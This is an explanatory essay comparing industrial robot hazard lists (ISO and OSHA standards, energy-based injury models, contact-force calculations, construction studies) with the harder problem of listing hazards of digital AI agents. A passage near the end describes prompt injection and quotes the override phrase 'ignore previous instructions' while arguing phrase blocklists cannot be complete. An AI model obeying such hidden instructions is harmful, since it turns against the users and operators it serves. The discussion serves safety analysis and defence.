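# Can the hazards of digital AI agents be listed?

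## The short hazard list in industrial robot safety

A hazard list sets out the ways a machine or system can hurt someone. Safety engineers in many industries work from such lists, and industrial robotics has one of the clearest. A factory robot is a programmable arm that welds, paints, stacks goods or feeds parts to other machines. It moves fast and carries heavy things, but its dangers fit on a page. The arm can hit a person, crush a hand against a fixture, throw what it was holding, give an electric shock or burst a pressurised hose. Engineers know what to build to protect people from each of these hazards.

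Companies now also give work to digital AI agents, which write code, send messages, pay invoices and try to change people's minds. These agents can do damage too, and a one-page list of their hazards would be convenient. Knowing how the robot list works and how much it leaves out helps show what a list for digital agents would have to achieve.

### Harm, hazard, situation, event, risk

*Safety of machinery* (2010), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the vocabulary and the method for machines of every kind. Engineers cite it as ISO 12100. More specific standards, including the one for robots, build on it.

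In an example robot cell, an arm behind a fence uses an air-powered gripper to pick rough castings off a conveyor and load them into a grinding machine. A gate in the fence lets a technician in for repairs.

ISO defines *harm* as "physical injury or damage to health". In the cell, the harm is the technician's broken wrist. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm. Some hazards, like the arm's motion, are present throughout normal use. Others appear without warning, as when the gripper breaks and a casting flies out. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, such as the technician standing inside the fence while the arm can still receive power. A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm, such as the arm starting up while the technician is inside. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so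 a slow arm and a fast one can present the same hazard but very different risks.

These distinctions do much to keep the list short. An arm can start unexpectedly because a controller fails, a sensor gives a stray signal, the power returns after a cut, or somebody leans on a switch. A list of all such events would be very long, but they all release the same hazard, which takes up one line of the hazard list.

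### Eight types, or seven

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote a guide to robot installations for its inspectors. The guide, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, groups the hazards into eight major types.

| Type | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Impact or collision | The arm, its tool or nearby equipment moves unexpectedly; a mobile robot drives into a worker |
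| Crushing and trapping | A limb ends up between the robot and another machine or a workpiece |
| Projectiles | A gripper fails and lets go of a part; a grinding wheel breaks up |
| Electrical | The power supply or a cord causes a shock, an arc flash or a fire |
| Hydraulic | A ruptured line produces a cutting stream of fluid, or loses pressure so that the arm drops |
| Pneumatic | A ruptured air line whips about |
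| Slips, trips and falls | Fluid leaks onto the floor; cables and hoses lie across a path |
| Environmental | The surroundings bring fumes, heat, dust, radiation, sparks, noise and so on |

Most rows name a fairly definite mechanism. The last row, "environmental", names a place, and OSHA introduces its examples with "such as, but not limited to", so the row includes anything in the surroundings that could injure a worker. This looseness causes only modest problems in a factory, where heat, dust and noise are familiar hazards and several have their own regulations. Still, the best-known short list in robot safety achieves its coverage partly by including an open-ended category.

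The division into eight groups is not fixed either. In a sample risk assessment at the end of the same guide, OSHA sorts hazards into seven groups: mechanical, electrical, thermal, ergonomic, slips and falls, machinery instability, and environmental. This list has no separate headings for hydraulic and pneumatic hazards, and it adds one for ergonomic hazards, such as awkward postures and long reaches, which nothing in the table above plainly covers. Both lists cover roughly the same hazards and differ mainly in how they group them, so an inspector could work with either.

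ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, workpieces, program and surrounding machinery. Each part has an annex of "significant hazards", meaning those that require the designer to do something specific. The annexes are informative, which means they give guidance but impose no requirements. The design requirements in part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) address hazardous substances, instability, temperature and fire, loss of power, failed components, stored energy, electrical, pneumatic and hydraulic parts, and lasers. Part 2 also addresses crushing and falling under lifting equipment, and vibration under the instructions for users. Cybersecurity is new in this edition.

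ISO also writes in Part 2 that, because robot installations vary so widely, "it is not possible to provide a list of all significant hazards". A few lines earlier, it describes the hazards of robot installations as well recognised and their sources as frequently unique to each installation. Both statements can be true because the short list covers kinds of hazard, which engineers know in advance. They don't know how those hazards will arise in a particular cell, for example that a technician's elbow will fit between the robot arm and a fence post.

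Annex B of ISO 12100 has tables of hazards, hazardous situations and hazardous events. ISO presents them as examples that clarify the concepts and assist the designer, and likewise does not claim that they are complete.

Even so, the hazard examples in the tables have barely changed, though ISO has been revising the standard for several years, partly because of AI and cyberattacks. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running commentary by a firm that sells risk-assessment software, reports almost no changes to Annex B in the third draft, of August 2026. For instance, "humidity" replaces "moisture", and "genetic alteration" replaces "mutation". According to IBF Solutions, the draft counts a security breach as a trigger for hazardous events and adds no new hazard for it. That is consistent with the definitions. An intruder who takes over the controller can make the arm swing,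 but the technician still needs protection from a swinging arm. A new cause like this doesn't lengthen the list, because nearly every item on it is a way for energy to reach a human body.

### From the list to the fence

A hazard list is of little use on its own. ISO places it inside a sequence of five steps, which the designer repeats until the remaining risk is low enough:

1. Determine the limits of the machine: its intended use, any reasonably foreseeable misuse, the space it needs and its working life.
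2. Identify the hazards and the situations that expose people to them.
3. Estimate the risk of each.
4. Evaluate whether that risk needs reducing.
5. Eliminate the hazard, or reduce its risk with protective measures.

The sequence rests on the pessimistic assumption that any hazard present on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm unless somebody takes a protective measure. This makes step 2 important, because a team that overlooks a hazard will take no measure against it, whereas a team that overestimates a risk will only buy a fence it didn't need.

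OSHA describes how a team assesses the risks of a robot. The team first lists every task that brings a person near the robot, including unrelated jobs such as changing a lamp overhead. It then lists the hazards of each task and rates each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the worker is exposed, and whether the worker could get out of the way. These ratings give a risk level, which determines how dependable the safety controls have to be. If the risk is medium or higher, the team must change the design or add a safeguard, and cannot use a warning sign or training as the main remedy.

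In the casting cell, the arm can strike someone, so a fence might surround it. An interlock stops the arm when the fence's gate is opened, and closing the gate does not by itself restart it. While a technician teaches the arm a new path from inside the fence, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, slow enough for a person to step aside. The technician also holds a three-position enabling switch. The arm moves only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the technician lets go in surprise or clenches the switch. Before repairs, the technician cuts the power and locks it off. An emergency stop covers any danger that gets past these measures, and a single human action must be enough to trigger it.

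Some installations have no fence because people and the robot share the work. One option there is to limit the robot's force. The company that installs the robot measures the force and pressure of each contact it expects and compares them with limits for the part of the body the robot would touch. OSHA notes that these limits aim to avoid pain, and that the robot should not touch a person's face, temples or throat.

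Each of these measures responds to something a device can sense or a barrier can block, such as a position, a speed, a force or an open gate. A light curtain stops the arm when anyone breaks the beam, for whatever reason. Part 2 of ISO's robot standard makes binding whole standards that consist of such quantities. One gives the minimum gaps that avoid crushing parts of the human body, and another explains how to calculate where to place a safeguard from the speed at which parts of the body approach. Designers of protective devices rely on the limited range of human body sizes and the roughly known loads at which bodies break.

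A short hazard list does not make robots harmless. OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan in which many accidents happened outside normal operation, during assembly, testing, programming and maintenance. In one of its examples, a worker entered a cell during automatic operation and was caught between the back of the arm and a post that the report called a "safety pole". In another, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could resume its program, and the arm struck the worker. The hazards were collision and crushing, the first two types in the table, but the people responsible had missed how a badly placed post or a clean reflector could lead to them. OSHA wants a separate assessment for each installation, even where the equipment is identical, because one robot may stand beside a wall and another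 beside a walkway.

### What the standards leave out

The list is short partly because of what robots are and partly because committees decided what to count. In the largest of these decisions, ISO excluded damage to domestic animals, property and the environment from the scope of ISO 12100. If the arm in the casting cell smashes the grinding machine and spills coolant into a stream, that isn't harm under the standard unless a person is injured or becomes ill.

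ISO 10218 also limits which robots and hazards it covers. Part 2 does not apply to robots used under water, in aircraft or space, in the military or law enforcement, in medicine or personal healthcare, or in the home. It excludes service robots because the public can have access to them. Even in factories, it does not cover the hazards of explosive atmospheres, ionising radiation, loads such as molten metal or acid, or robots that ride on mobile platforms. It also leaves out noise, although ISO concedes that noise could be a significant hazard.

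Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) also assumes a workplace where the public is absent and everyone allowed near the robot is a working adult. This assumption shortens the hazard list as much as any fact about mechanics does, because trained adults who have read the procedure behave within a fairly narrow range. A standard that had to allow for toddlers would need a longer list, because their behavior varies more.

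These three exclusions seem likely to stay for now. The second draft of the revised ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps them, along with the same definition of harm. It adds a note that the method can be "equally effective" for assessing damage to animals, property or the environment, but the note doesn't list any hazards to property. The draft also covers artificial intelligence, but only as a component of a machine and only for its effect on the machine's safety.

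As of late 2026, the 2010 edition is still current. The first draft of its successor, from December 2024, failed at the European level, and the second failed in late 2025 at both the European and the international level, according to IBF Solutions' April 2026 slides, *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026). One dispute is over the term "tolerable risk", which is common in international standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* explains that the European Union's new Machinery Regulation does not recognise the term and uses "residual risk" instead. Voting on a third draft closed on 15 September 2026, according to Certifico (2026), an Italian publisher on technical regulation. The new regulation applies from 20 January 2027, possibly before the general standard that supports it has been updated. The committees mainly disagree about when risk is low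 enough and which guards belong on moving transmission parts, rather than about the list of hazards.

### Agents without an arm

A digital agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, with little human review of each step. A person gives it a goal, and it chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running a command, reading the result, sending an email, waiting for the reply and making a payment.

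Suppose the company that owns the casting cell puts such an agent in its office. The agent writes and runs code, such as a script that tidies the order database. It sends messages to suppliers and customers, and moves money to pay for castings. It also persuades people, for instance by talking a hesitant customer into a larger contract. Many agents do only one or two of these four things, but together they cover a large part of what companies want from agents.

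All four can go wrong: the script could delete a year of orders, a message could disclose one customer's prices to another, a payment could go to a fraudster with a convincing invoice, and the customer could sign a contract he cannot afford. None of these cases involves physical injury or damage to health, so none counts as harm under the definition in ISO 12100, although the company and its customers would consider themselves harmed. Most of the losses are to property, which machinery standards exclude. The people affected are members of the public, who are not allowed in the building under robot standards. Several of the losses also depend on what someone else does next, such as whether a competitor uses the prices or the bank completes the transfer.

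The robot engineer's practice carries over only partly to digital agents. A company can restrict what an agent's accounts and passwords give it access to, and these permissions resemble the limits of use in step 1. The difficulty starts at step 2. The robot engineer begins that step with seven or eight types of hazard and a good idea of what each looks like. The agent's designer would need a list that was just as short, covered every harm worth preventing, specified what to look for in a particular system, and contained only items that a program could detect before the damage was done. Does such a list exist, and if not, what can take its place?

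## What makes a hazard list bounded

The hazards of a robot can be listed on a page because, although a machine can hurt someone in thousands of ways, nearly all of them involve energy passing into the person's body. The psychologist James Gibson described injury in these terms in 1961. William Haddon, an American physician and road safety official, developed the idea into a general account of injury in papers from 1963 to 1973.

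### Energy and the body

Energy injures a body when it arrives in larger amounts, or faster, than the body can withstand. Runyan and Baker summarise Haddon's account this way in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*. For example, a person who jumps off a table onto a mattress loses as much energy on landing as one who jumps onto concrete, but the concrete stops the fall in a few thousandths of a second and may break an ankle.

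Haddon counted only a few types of energy: kinetic, thermal, chemical, electrical and ionising radiation. He compared them to the microbes that cause infectious disease. A doctor who knows which microbe causes an infection can look for ways to stop it before it reaches the patient, and Haddon wanted safety specialists to do the same with energy. He drew up ten strategies. The first is to avoid building up the energy at all, and later ones include reducing the amount and putting a barrier in its path. Runyan and Baker note that most of the strategies change people's surroundings and don't rely on people being careful.

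The company could replace the casting cell's air-powered gripper with an electric one, which would remove a pressurised hose. It could also slow the arm down. The cell already has a fence.

All eight types of hazard in OSHA's robot guide come down to a few forms of energy.

| Hazard type | Energy that does the damage |
|---|---|
| Collision, crushing, projectiles | Movement of the arm, the tool or a loose part |
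| Electrical | Electric current, or heat from an arc flash or fire |
| Hydraulic, pneumatic | Pressure, which becomes a jet of fluid or a whipping hose; gravity, if the arm drops |
| Slips, trips and falls | The worker's own body, falling under gravity |
| Environmental | Heat, chemical reactions from fumes and dust, radiation, and vibrating air in the case of noise |

OSHA left its "environmental" type open-ended. Such an entry is less necessary in a list of energy forms, because heat or moving objects in the surroundings injure a body in the same way as heat or moving parts in the robot. The designer can take each form of energy in turn and ask where it is present, rather than try to imagine everything that might be near the cell.

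A list compiled from accident reports can always miss an accident that hasn't happened yet. The forms of energy come from physics, so a new kind of gripper doesn't add to them. People still choose how many entries to divide them into. *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition*, a 2013 research summary for builders from the Construction Industry Institute, lists ten: gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. Five of these (gravity, motion, mechanical, pressure and sound) are forms of mechanical energy, but builders find it helpful to look for them separately.

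All of this depends on ISO's narrow definition of harm. If harm also includes lost property or money, energy is a much poorer guide to hazards. For example, a script that deletes a year of order records uses about as much electricity as one that backs them up.

### Cases that fit badly

Even some physical injuries don't come from excess energy. If nitrogen leaks into a closed room, it can displace the oxygen and suffocate a worker without striking, burning or poisoning him. In 1963 Haddon put such cases in a second group, injuries caused by interference with the body's normal exchange of energy. Drowning, carbon monoxide poisoning and frostbite also belong there. The second group keeps the account complete but gives it two principles instead of one, so a designer has to look for missing oxygen as well as excess energy.

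The Construction Industry Institute classifies suffocation less carefully. It lists inert gas under "chemical", with toxic and corrosive substances, although inert gas hardly reacts with anything. It puts poor posture under "motion", as lifting, straining or bending. This makes some sense for a bad lift, which loads the spine. But a worker who bends over a low conveyor a thousand times a day supplies the energy himself, and no single bend does much damage, so it would be hard to set a limit for one bend as an engineer can for one blow.

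"Biological" is the oddest of the ten entries because it covers bacteria, viruses, insects and badly handled food, none of which is a form of energy. Haddon treated infection as a parallel to injury rather than a kind of injury. The entry for radiation also includes "lighting issues", but a dark stairwell is dangerous because it has too little light, not because of radiation.

These oddities matter little on a building site, where the list's purpose is to jog people's memories, but more to the claim that physics closes the list. Physics closes most of it, but the people who drew it up had to find a place for the remaining hazards, which are fortunately few and familiar. A larger gap is that the energy account covers injuries well but largely misses illness caused by what a person perceives and expects. An operator who sleeps badly because the arm frightens him, for example, may suffer real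 damage to his health that no flow of energy from the machine explains.

### Three tests for a hazard list

Hazard lists can succeed or fail in different ways, and three tests help to compare them:

- A list is *closed* if every harm in scope falls under one of its items, without an "other" entry.
- It is *informative* if its items tell a designer what to look for in a particular system.
- It is *checkable* if a device or program can detect or measure its items before harm occurs.

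The tests are this reference's own and don't come from a safety standard. They are useful together because a list can easily pass one by failing another. A list with the single item "anything that can injure a person" is closed, but nobody could design a cell with it. A log of every accident at one factory is informative, and an engineer could probably fit a sensor for many of its entries, but the next accident may be of a kind not in the log.

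The energy list does fairly well on all three. It is closed for injuries, apart from the awkward cases. It is informative because energy has sources that a designer can find in a drawing or on the factory floor, such as a raised weight, a compressed spring, a live cable or a hot surface. It is checkable, at least for the main robot hazards, because instruments can measure the relevant quantities. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that safety limits for robots typically restrict forces, velocities, accelerations, energy transfer or space.

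### How fast may a robot touch someone?

The speed limit for a robot that works beside people is an example of what "checkable" means. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists force and pressure limits for each area of the body.

ISO distinguishes *transient* contact, in which the robot bumps into a person who can recoil, from *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot can trap part of the person's body against something else. People tolerate transient contact better.

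An engineer can turn a force limit into a speed limit in three steps, which *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out:

1. Treat the body part as a spring with stiffness k, in newtons per metre. Pressing a spring until it pushes back with force F takes an energy of F²/(2k). With F set to the limit for that body part, this is the most energy the contact may transfer.
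2. Assume the worst about the collision, namely that the robot and the body part don't bounce apart and that all the energy of their relative motion goes into the body. That energy is ½μv², where v is the relative speed and μ is the *reduced mass* of the pair.
3. Set the two energies equal and solve for the speed: **v = F / √(μk)**.

The reduced mass, μ, combines the mass of the body part, m_h, with the effective mass of the robot, m_r, according to 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r. If both can move, μ is smaller than either mass, because some of the motion continues after the impact. If the body part is trapped, its mass is effectively infinite and μ equals m_r. For m_r, ISO lets engineers use the mass of whatever the robot is carrying plus half the mass of its moving parts.

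*Safe physical HRI* (2019) works through an impact on the chest by a robot with 23.9 kilograms of moving parts and no load. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, give values for a trapped upper arm and a somewhat heavier robot. The formula gives these results:

| | Chest, free to recoil | Upper arm, trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit F | 240 N | 150 N |
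| Stiffness k | 25,000 N/m | 30,000 N/m |
| Mass of body part m_h | 40 kg | treated as infinite |
| Effective robot mass m_r | 11.95 kg | 14 kg |
| Reduced mass μ | 9.2 kg | 14 kg |
| Highest speed v | 0.50 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

For the chest, √(9.2 × 25,000) is about 480, and 240 divided by 480 gives half a metre per second, roughly a slow walking pace. The chest then receives a little over one joule of energy. The trapped arm gets less than half that speed, partly because its force limit is lower and partly because it can't move out of the way.

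For this robot and the trapped arm, the formula gives a speed slightly below the flat limit of 250 millimetres per second that applies while a technician teaches the robot. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of ISO's new robot standard treats any contact below that flat limit as safe in a reduced-speed mode.

Other parts of the body have their own stiffness values and force limits. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, three times that of the chest. The force limit there is 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that.

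A robot that always moves slowly enough to touch someone safely wastes time when nobody is near. It can instead measure the distance to the nearest person and keep its speed low enough to stop before reaching them. Lucci and colleagues write this speed limit as the distance divided by the stopping time. A robot that needs half a second to stop may approach at two metres per second when the person is a metre away. At ten centimetres the limit is 0.2 metres per second, which is lower than the formula's limit for touching a trapped arm, so they combine the two rules.

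All of these quantities are available before anyone gets hurt. Companies also have to measure the actual contacts. The spring in the measuring device may be stiffer or softer than the body part it represents, and the engineer then has to convert the reading, as the German accident insurers' association (DGUV) explains in its *guideline for conversion table cobots* (2022).

The calculation is approximate. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) points out that the calculation uses a single spring constant for the body. Lucci and colleagues call half the robot's mass a rough approximation, because the mass that a person feels depends on the arm's posture and direction of movement. An engineer who ignores this may slow the robot needlessly or exceed the limits without noticing. ISO expected the values to change in later editions.

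A more basic limitation is that the safe force depends on what the robot is holding. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a weak, force-limited robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. The chest calculation converts a pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre into a force limit of 240 newtons by assuming that the robot touches at least one square centimetre of skin. If a point with an area of one square millimetre presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, the pressure is about four times the limit. The knife is still on the energy list, under movement, and the engineer can calculate a limit for it, but only after noticing that the robot will be holding one.

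### Six construction crews

Building sites are a good place to study how often people miss hazards, because the work changes from day to day and crews have to look for hazards themselves. *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics* (Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner, 2013) reports a six-crew test of a programme built around the ten energy sources. Three crews worked on a modular construction project in the southeastern United States, and three on a gas-fired power plant. The Construction Industry Institute funded the research.

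The researchers followed each crew for 16 four-hour work periods. Before each period, the crew held its usual safety meeting, and the researchers counted the hazards the crew identified. Two site safety managers and a member of the research team then watched the work and recorded the hazards the crew encountered. The crew's score was the share of those hazards that it had identified beforehand.

For the first six periods, no crew had the programme. The researchers then introduced it to one crew at each site, to another crew two periods later, and to the last crew two periods after that. The staggered start helps rule out other explanations. If a nearby accident or a new site rule had made everyone more careful, all three crews' scores would have risen at the same time. For each crew, the researchers also projected the earlier scores forward and compared the projection with the actual scores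 after the programme began.

| Crew | Before | After | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 40% | 66% | 26 |
| Electrical | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| Hydro-testing | 39% | 77% | 38 |
| Civil | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Plumbing and piping | 30% | 53% | 23 |
| Equipment operators | 46% | 64% | 18 |

The crews identified an average of 38% of the hazards before the programme and 64% afterwards, according to the scores in the table. Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner put the improvement at 31%, which is a weighted average in percentage points, since a relative rise of 31% would have taken the crews to only about 50%. The plain average of the six gains is 25 points. Either figure is a large improvement, and all six crews also did significantly better on a separate test with photographs of building sites.

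It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the energy list. The energy cues were one of four parts of the programme. The crews also had a detailed scale for rating the quality of their safety meetings, which gave them goals, feedback for their supervisors, and a picture of how better crews behave. Any of these could have made the meetings more thorough. The Construction Industry Institute reports broadly similar gains in trials of two other tools, a virtual building site and a magnetic hazard board. Both tools combined the energy cues with other aids, so these trials don't isolate the cues' effect either. Doing so would require testing a crew with the cues alone, or one with everything except the cues.

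The scores also depend on what the observers noticed. If the two managers and the researcher overlooked a hazard that the crew also missed, it was not counted, and the true share of hazards identified would be lower than the table shows.

*Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals* (Albert, Jeelani and Han, 2020) describes why people overlook hazards. Many stop searching once they have found a few obvious ones, such as trips and falls. They concentrate on the main task and ignore what is happening around it. They are also more likely to miss hazards that cause harm slowly. In an eye-tracking example, one person looked straight at a welding job and didn't report the fumes. A list of energy sources should help with these lapses because it gives people a reason to keep searching after they have found the hazards from gravity, such as falls.

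After the programme, the crews still missed more than a third of the recorded hazards. They had a nearly closed list of categories, but they couldn't tell from it which cylinder was leaking or which cable was live.

### What the drawings didn't show

Construction crews have little time, and their sites keep changing. We might expect engineers to do much better when they have a fixed design and several days to study it. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist at the University of Bielefeld, poses the problem for them as two questions in *Ontological Analysis* (2005): have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know?

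J. R. Taylor of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark had tried to answer these questions more than twenty years earlier. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) wrote that an analyst should know which types of hazard he has found and which remain uninvestigated, but that there had been no theoretical framework for discussing this. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, by Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), details a practical trial. The unit belonged to a Danish company, Grindsted Products, and boiled methanol off a urethane product. The main danger was that methanol would escape and catch fire.

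Taylor and colleagues define completeness as the share of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds. An alternative definition uses the share of expected loss, so that missing a serious hazard matters more than missing a trivial one. Calculating either share requires knowing the total, which is what the analysis is meant to find. The team instead compared the methods' results with one another, with accident histories from similar plants, and with what happened when the real unit started up.

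The team began with HAZOP, a method in which a group asks how each flow, temperature or pressure could depart from the design. It then considered ten ways an operator could get each step of the operating procedure wrong, such as acting too early, too late, in the wrong direction or on the wrong object. The report describes these ten as a logically complete list, though the last, "wrong action", works much like an "other" entry. As a cross-check, the team spent twenty minutes on a checklist drawn from about 2,000 accidents and found one more hazard.

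The team identified about 200 significant hazards from the drawings. Checks on the finished unit revealed about twenty more, so the team had found roughly 90% of the total from the drawings. That result is impressive, but the percentage is probably a little high because it assumes that no further hazards remained, and the team wrote its report immediately after the unit started up. The analysis also left out repair and maintenance, when many robot accidents happen.

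Some of the twenty hazards involved details that the drawings didn't include. For example, a neatly installed drain would have sent a jet of hot water against a neighbouring pipe and splashed the operator. A more revealing omission was the height of the components. Taylor and colleagues describe HAZOP as "internally complete", meaning that it can cover every disturbance within a model of the plant's energy and materials. Gravity is on every energy list, but this model left it out because the analysis forms had no place for height and the information was hard to get at the time. Methanol later escaped by flowing back down a raised pipe and through a pump.

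Internal completeness therefore depends on the model. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) quotes a colleague, Drew Rae, who says it requires the analyst to have a complete causal model of the system for the properties of interest and to keep that model accurate. Completeness also depends on the people doing the analysis. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues point out in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that a HAZOP team may consider nearly every deviation and still fail to recognise a cause or a consequence.

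A team can find a hazard and then lose track of it. In the last days of testing, the engineers at Grindsted discovered that a single controller fault could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had found a general version of this problem during the design, but the note on the action sheet was ambiguous and partial fixes had reduced the problem, so nobody had finished solving it.

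## Harm that passes through other people and systems

The engineers at Grindsted overlooked one way for methanol to escape, but they knew that escaped methanol would run downhill, evaporate and burn if it met a spark. The effects of an email sent outside the company are harder to predict because they depend on who opens it and what that person decides to do.

### One spreadsheet, three readers

Suppose the office agent at the castings company makes a spreadsheet of unpaid bills. Each row gives a customer's name, the name and phone number of the person who handles its payments, an invoice number, the amount owed and the due date. The agent emails the file to one address.

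If the address belongs to the company's accountant, she uses the file to prepare the accounts and nobody is worse off. If the agent has picked a similar name from the contact list, the file may instead reach a customer, who learns which of his competitors pay late and gets the phone numbers of several dozen people who never gave them to him. The address might also belong to a man who has been posing as the company's auditor. He writes to every customer in the file to say that the company has changed banks, quoting the right invoice number and amount, and two of them pay him a total of €38,000.

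The file is identical in all three cases, so a program that inspected only the file could not distinguish between them.

Harm is *mediated* if it occurs only because another person or system responds to what the agent did. The fraud is a clear example, since nobody loses money until the man writes his letters and the customers pay. The misdirected email is less clear, because under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an unauthorised disclosure of personal data is a breach whether or not anyone reads the data. But if the customer deletes the email unopened, it is hard to say who has suffered, so most of the harm from the misdirected email is mediated too.

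The term "another system" needs a boundary, because a database that carries out a delete command also responds, in a sense. It makes more sense to treat the database as part of the agent's equipment, like the motors in the robot arm, because it does what the command specifies every time and the designer can look that up. Another company's payment software counts as another system because it follows rules that the designer neither sets nor sees. A few things fall in between, such as a spam filter at the company's own mail provider.

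### Delayed, indirect and unlikely harm

Mediated harm is easy to confuse with delayed harm. If an agent schedules a script to delete the order archive at the end of the quarter, the damage comes weeks later, but nobody has to respond for it to happen. Mediated harm can be very quick. If an agent publishes a false report about a company, other firms' trading programs may sell the company's shares within a second.

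All mediated harm is indirect, but plenty of indirect harm involves no response from anyone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. Any intermediate step makes a harm indirect. If the arm in the casting cell knocks over a rack and the rack falls on the technician, the arm has injured him indirectly. An engineer can calculate where the rack will fall, but she cannot calculate how the man who receives the spreadsheet will respond.

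Harm that depends on another person's action can still be likely. An agent that posts a working bank password on a public forum causes no loss by itself, but somebody will almost certainly use the password. Direct harm can also be improbable, as when a casting flies through the only gap in the fence and is very unlikely to hit anyone. The need for another person to act first is therefore a poor reason for a designer to ignore a harm.

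### Infinitely many actions

A quick argument against listing the hazards of digital agents is that they can do indefinitely many things. An agent with a command line can run any program, and one with an email account can send any message.

This argument would wrongly imply that a robot arm's hazards can't be listed. The arm moves continuously, so it can follow infinitely many paths from the conveyor to the grinding machine, but its hazards still fit on a page. Engineers assess any path by how fast the arm could hit someone and with what force, so they don't need to list every path. Some digital actions can be grouped just as easily. Infinitely many scripts would empty the order database, and the company can stop all of them by withholding permission to delete.

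Some lists fail because they would need infinitely many entries. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against one such list in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Some developers try to block known attack phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", but David C points out that an attacker can rephrase the instruction in infinitely many ways. Each entry covers only one wording, so the list can never be complete. The robot list avoids this problem because each of its entries covers infinitely many movements. Whether digital agents can have entries of that kind depends on how their actions lead to harm, not on how many actions they can take.

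### The argument from responses

A stronger argument starts from the energy account of injury:

1. The robot list is short because all the harm in scope passes through a few physical quantities near the machine.
2. Much of the harm from digital agents passes through the way recipients interpret what the agent did and respond to it.
3. These responses share no quantity that a designer could measure and limit in the way that engineers limit energy.
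4. So no hazard list for digital agents can be closed, informative and checkable at once.

Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion also assumes that only a shared quantity can make a list short. This assumption fails when the agent's surroundings are small enough. If the mail system lets the agent write only to the accountant, the designer can make a short list of everything that might go wrong with the spreadsheet. The restriction keeps the list short, much as keeping the public out of the building does in the robot standards. The argument therefore applies at most to agents whose actions can reach people and systems that the designer doesn't know. Many companies want such agents, because an agent that can write only to the accountant can't chase a late payment.

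### Robots and human behaviour

An objection to this contrast is that robots also injure people through human behaviour. The service worker in OSHA's example would have been safe if he had not cleaned the reflector.

The two cases differ in the order of events. In the robot cell, the machine does the damage after the person acts, so a safety device on the machine, such as a light curtain, can still prevent the injury. In the fraud, people do the damage after the agent has acted. By the time the false auditor decides what to write to the customers, the email is in his inbox and no device attached to the agent can stop him.

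The robot list might also be short because robots do repetitive work, rather than because of physics. An arm that loads castings, for example, does one job for years. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes a much freer arrangement, in which AI coding agents control robot arms and take instructions from users. In one class of test cases, the user has a legitimate goal but doesn't realise that the instruction is dangerous in the current surroundings. The physical dangers in the study include injury, fire, and electrical and chemical hazards, all already on the energy list. The study also covers property damage, wasted goods, compromised computer systems and prohibited content, which lie outside ISO's definition of harm.

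So more varied tasks do not seem to add forms of energy to the list, but they make the list less informative. The designer of the casting cell knows that the gripper will hold castings, while the designer of a general-purpose arm has to allow for a user who asks it to put a sealed can on a hot plate.

### How much digital harm depends on a response?

Much digital harm does not depend on anyone's response. A script that deletes a year of orders has done its damage as soon as it finishes. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives another example, a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. This case looks like a robot hazard, because the agent uses up the service's limited capacity at a rate that a program can measure and cap.

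A list of harms like these could be fairly short. The other harms are harder to list, and adopting ISO's narrow definition, which would restrict the list to physical harm, would not exclude them all, because words can also lead to injury. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan to take her off her seizure medication over about 25 days, and that she followed it and died about two days after her last dose. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. If they are true, text that would not harm most readers contributed to a death through one reader's decision to act on it.

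*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) responds to the objection that AI is only software by arguing that software's effects depend on the decisions it informs and the actions it enables. An assessment therefore has to include influence through human operators as well as anything the system does automatically. A model with no tools can still cause harm if somebody relies on its answer.

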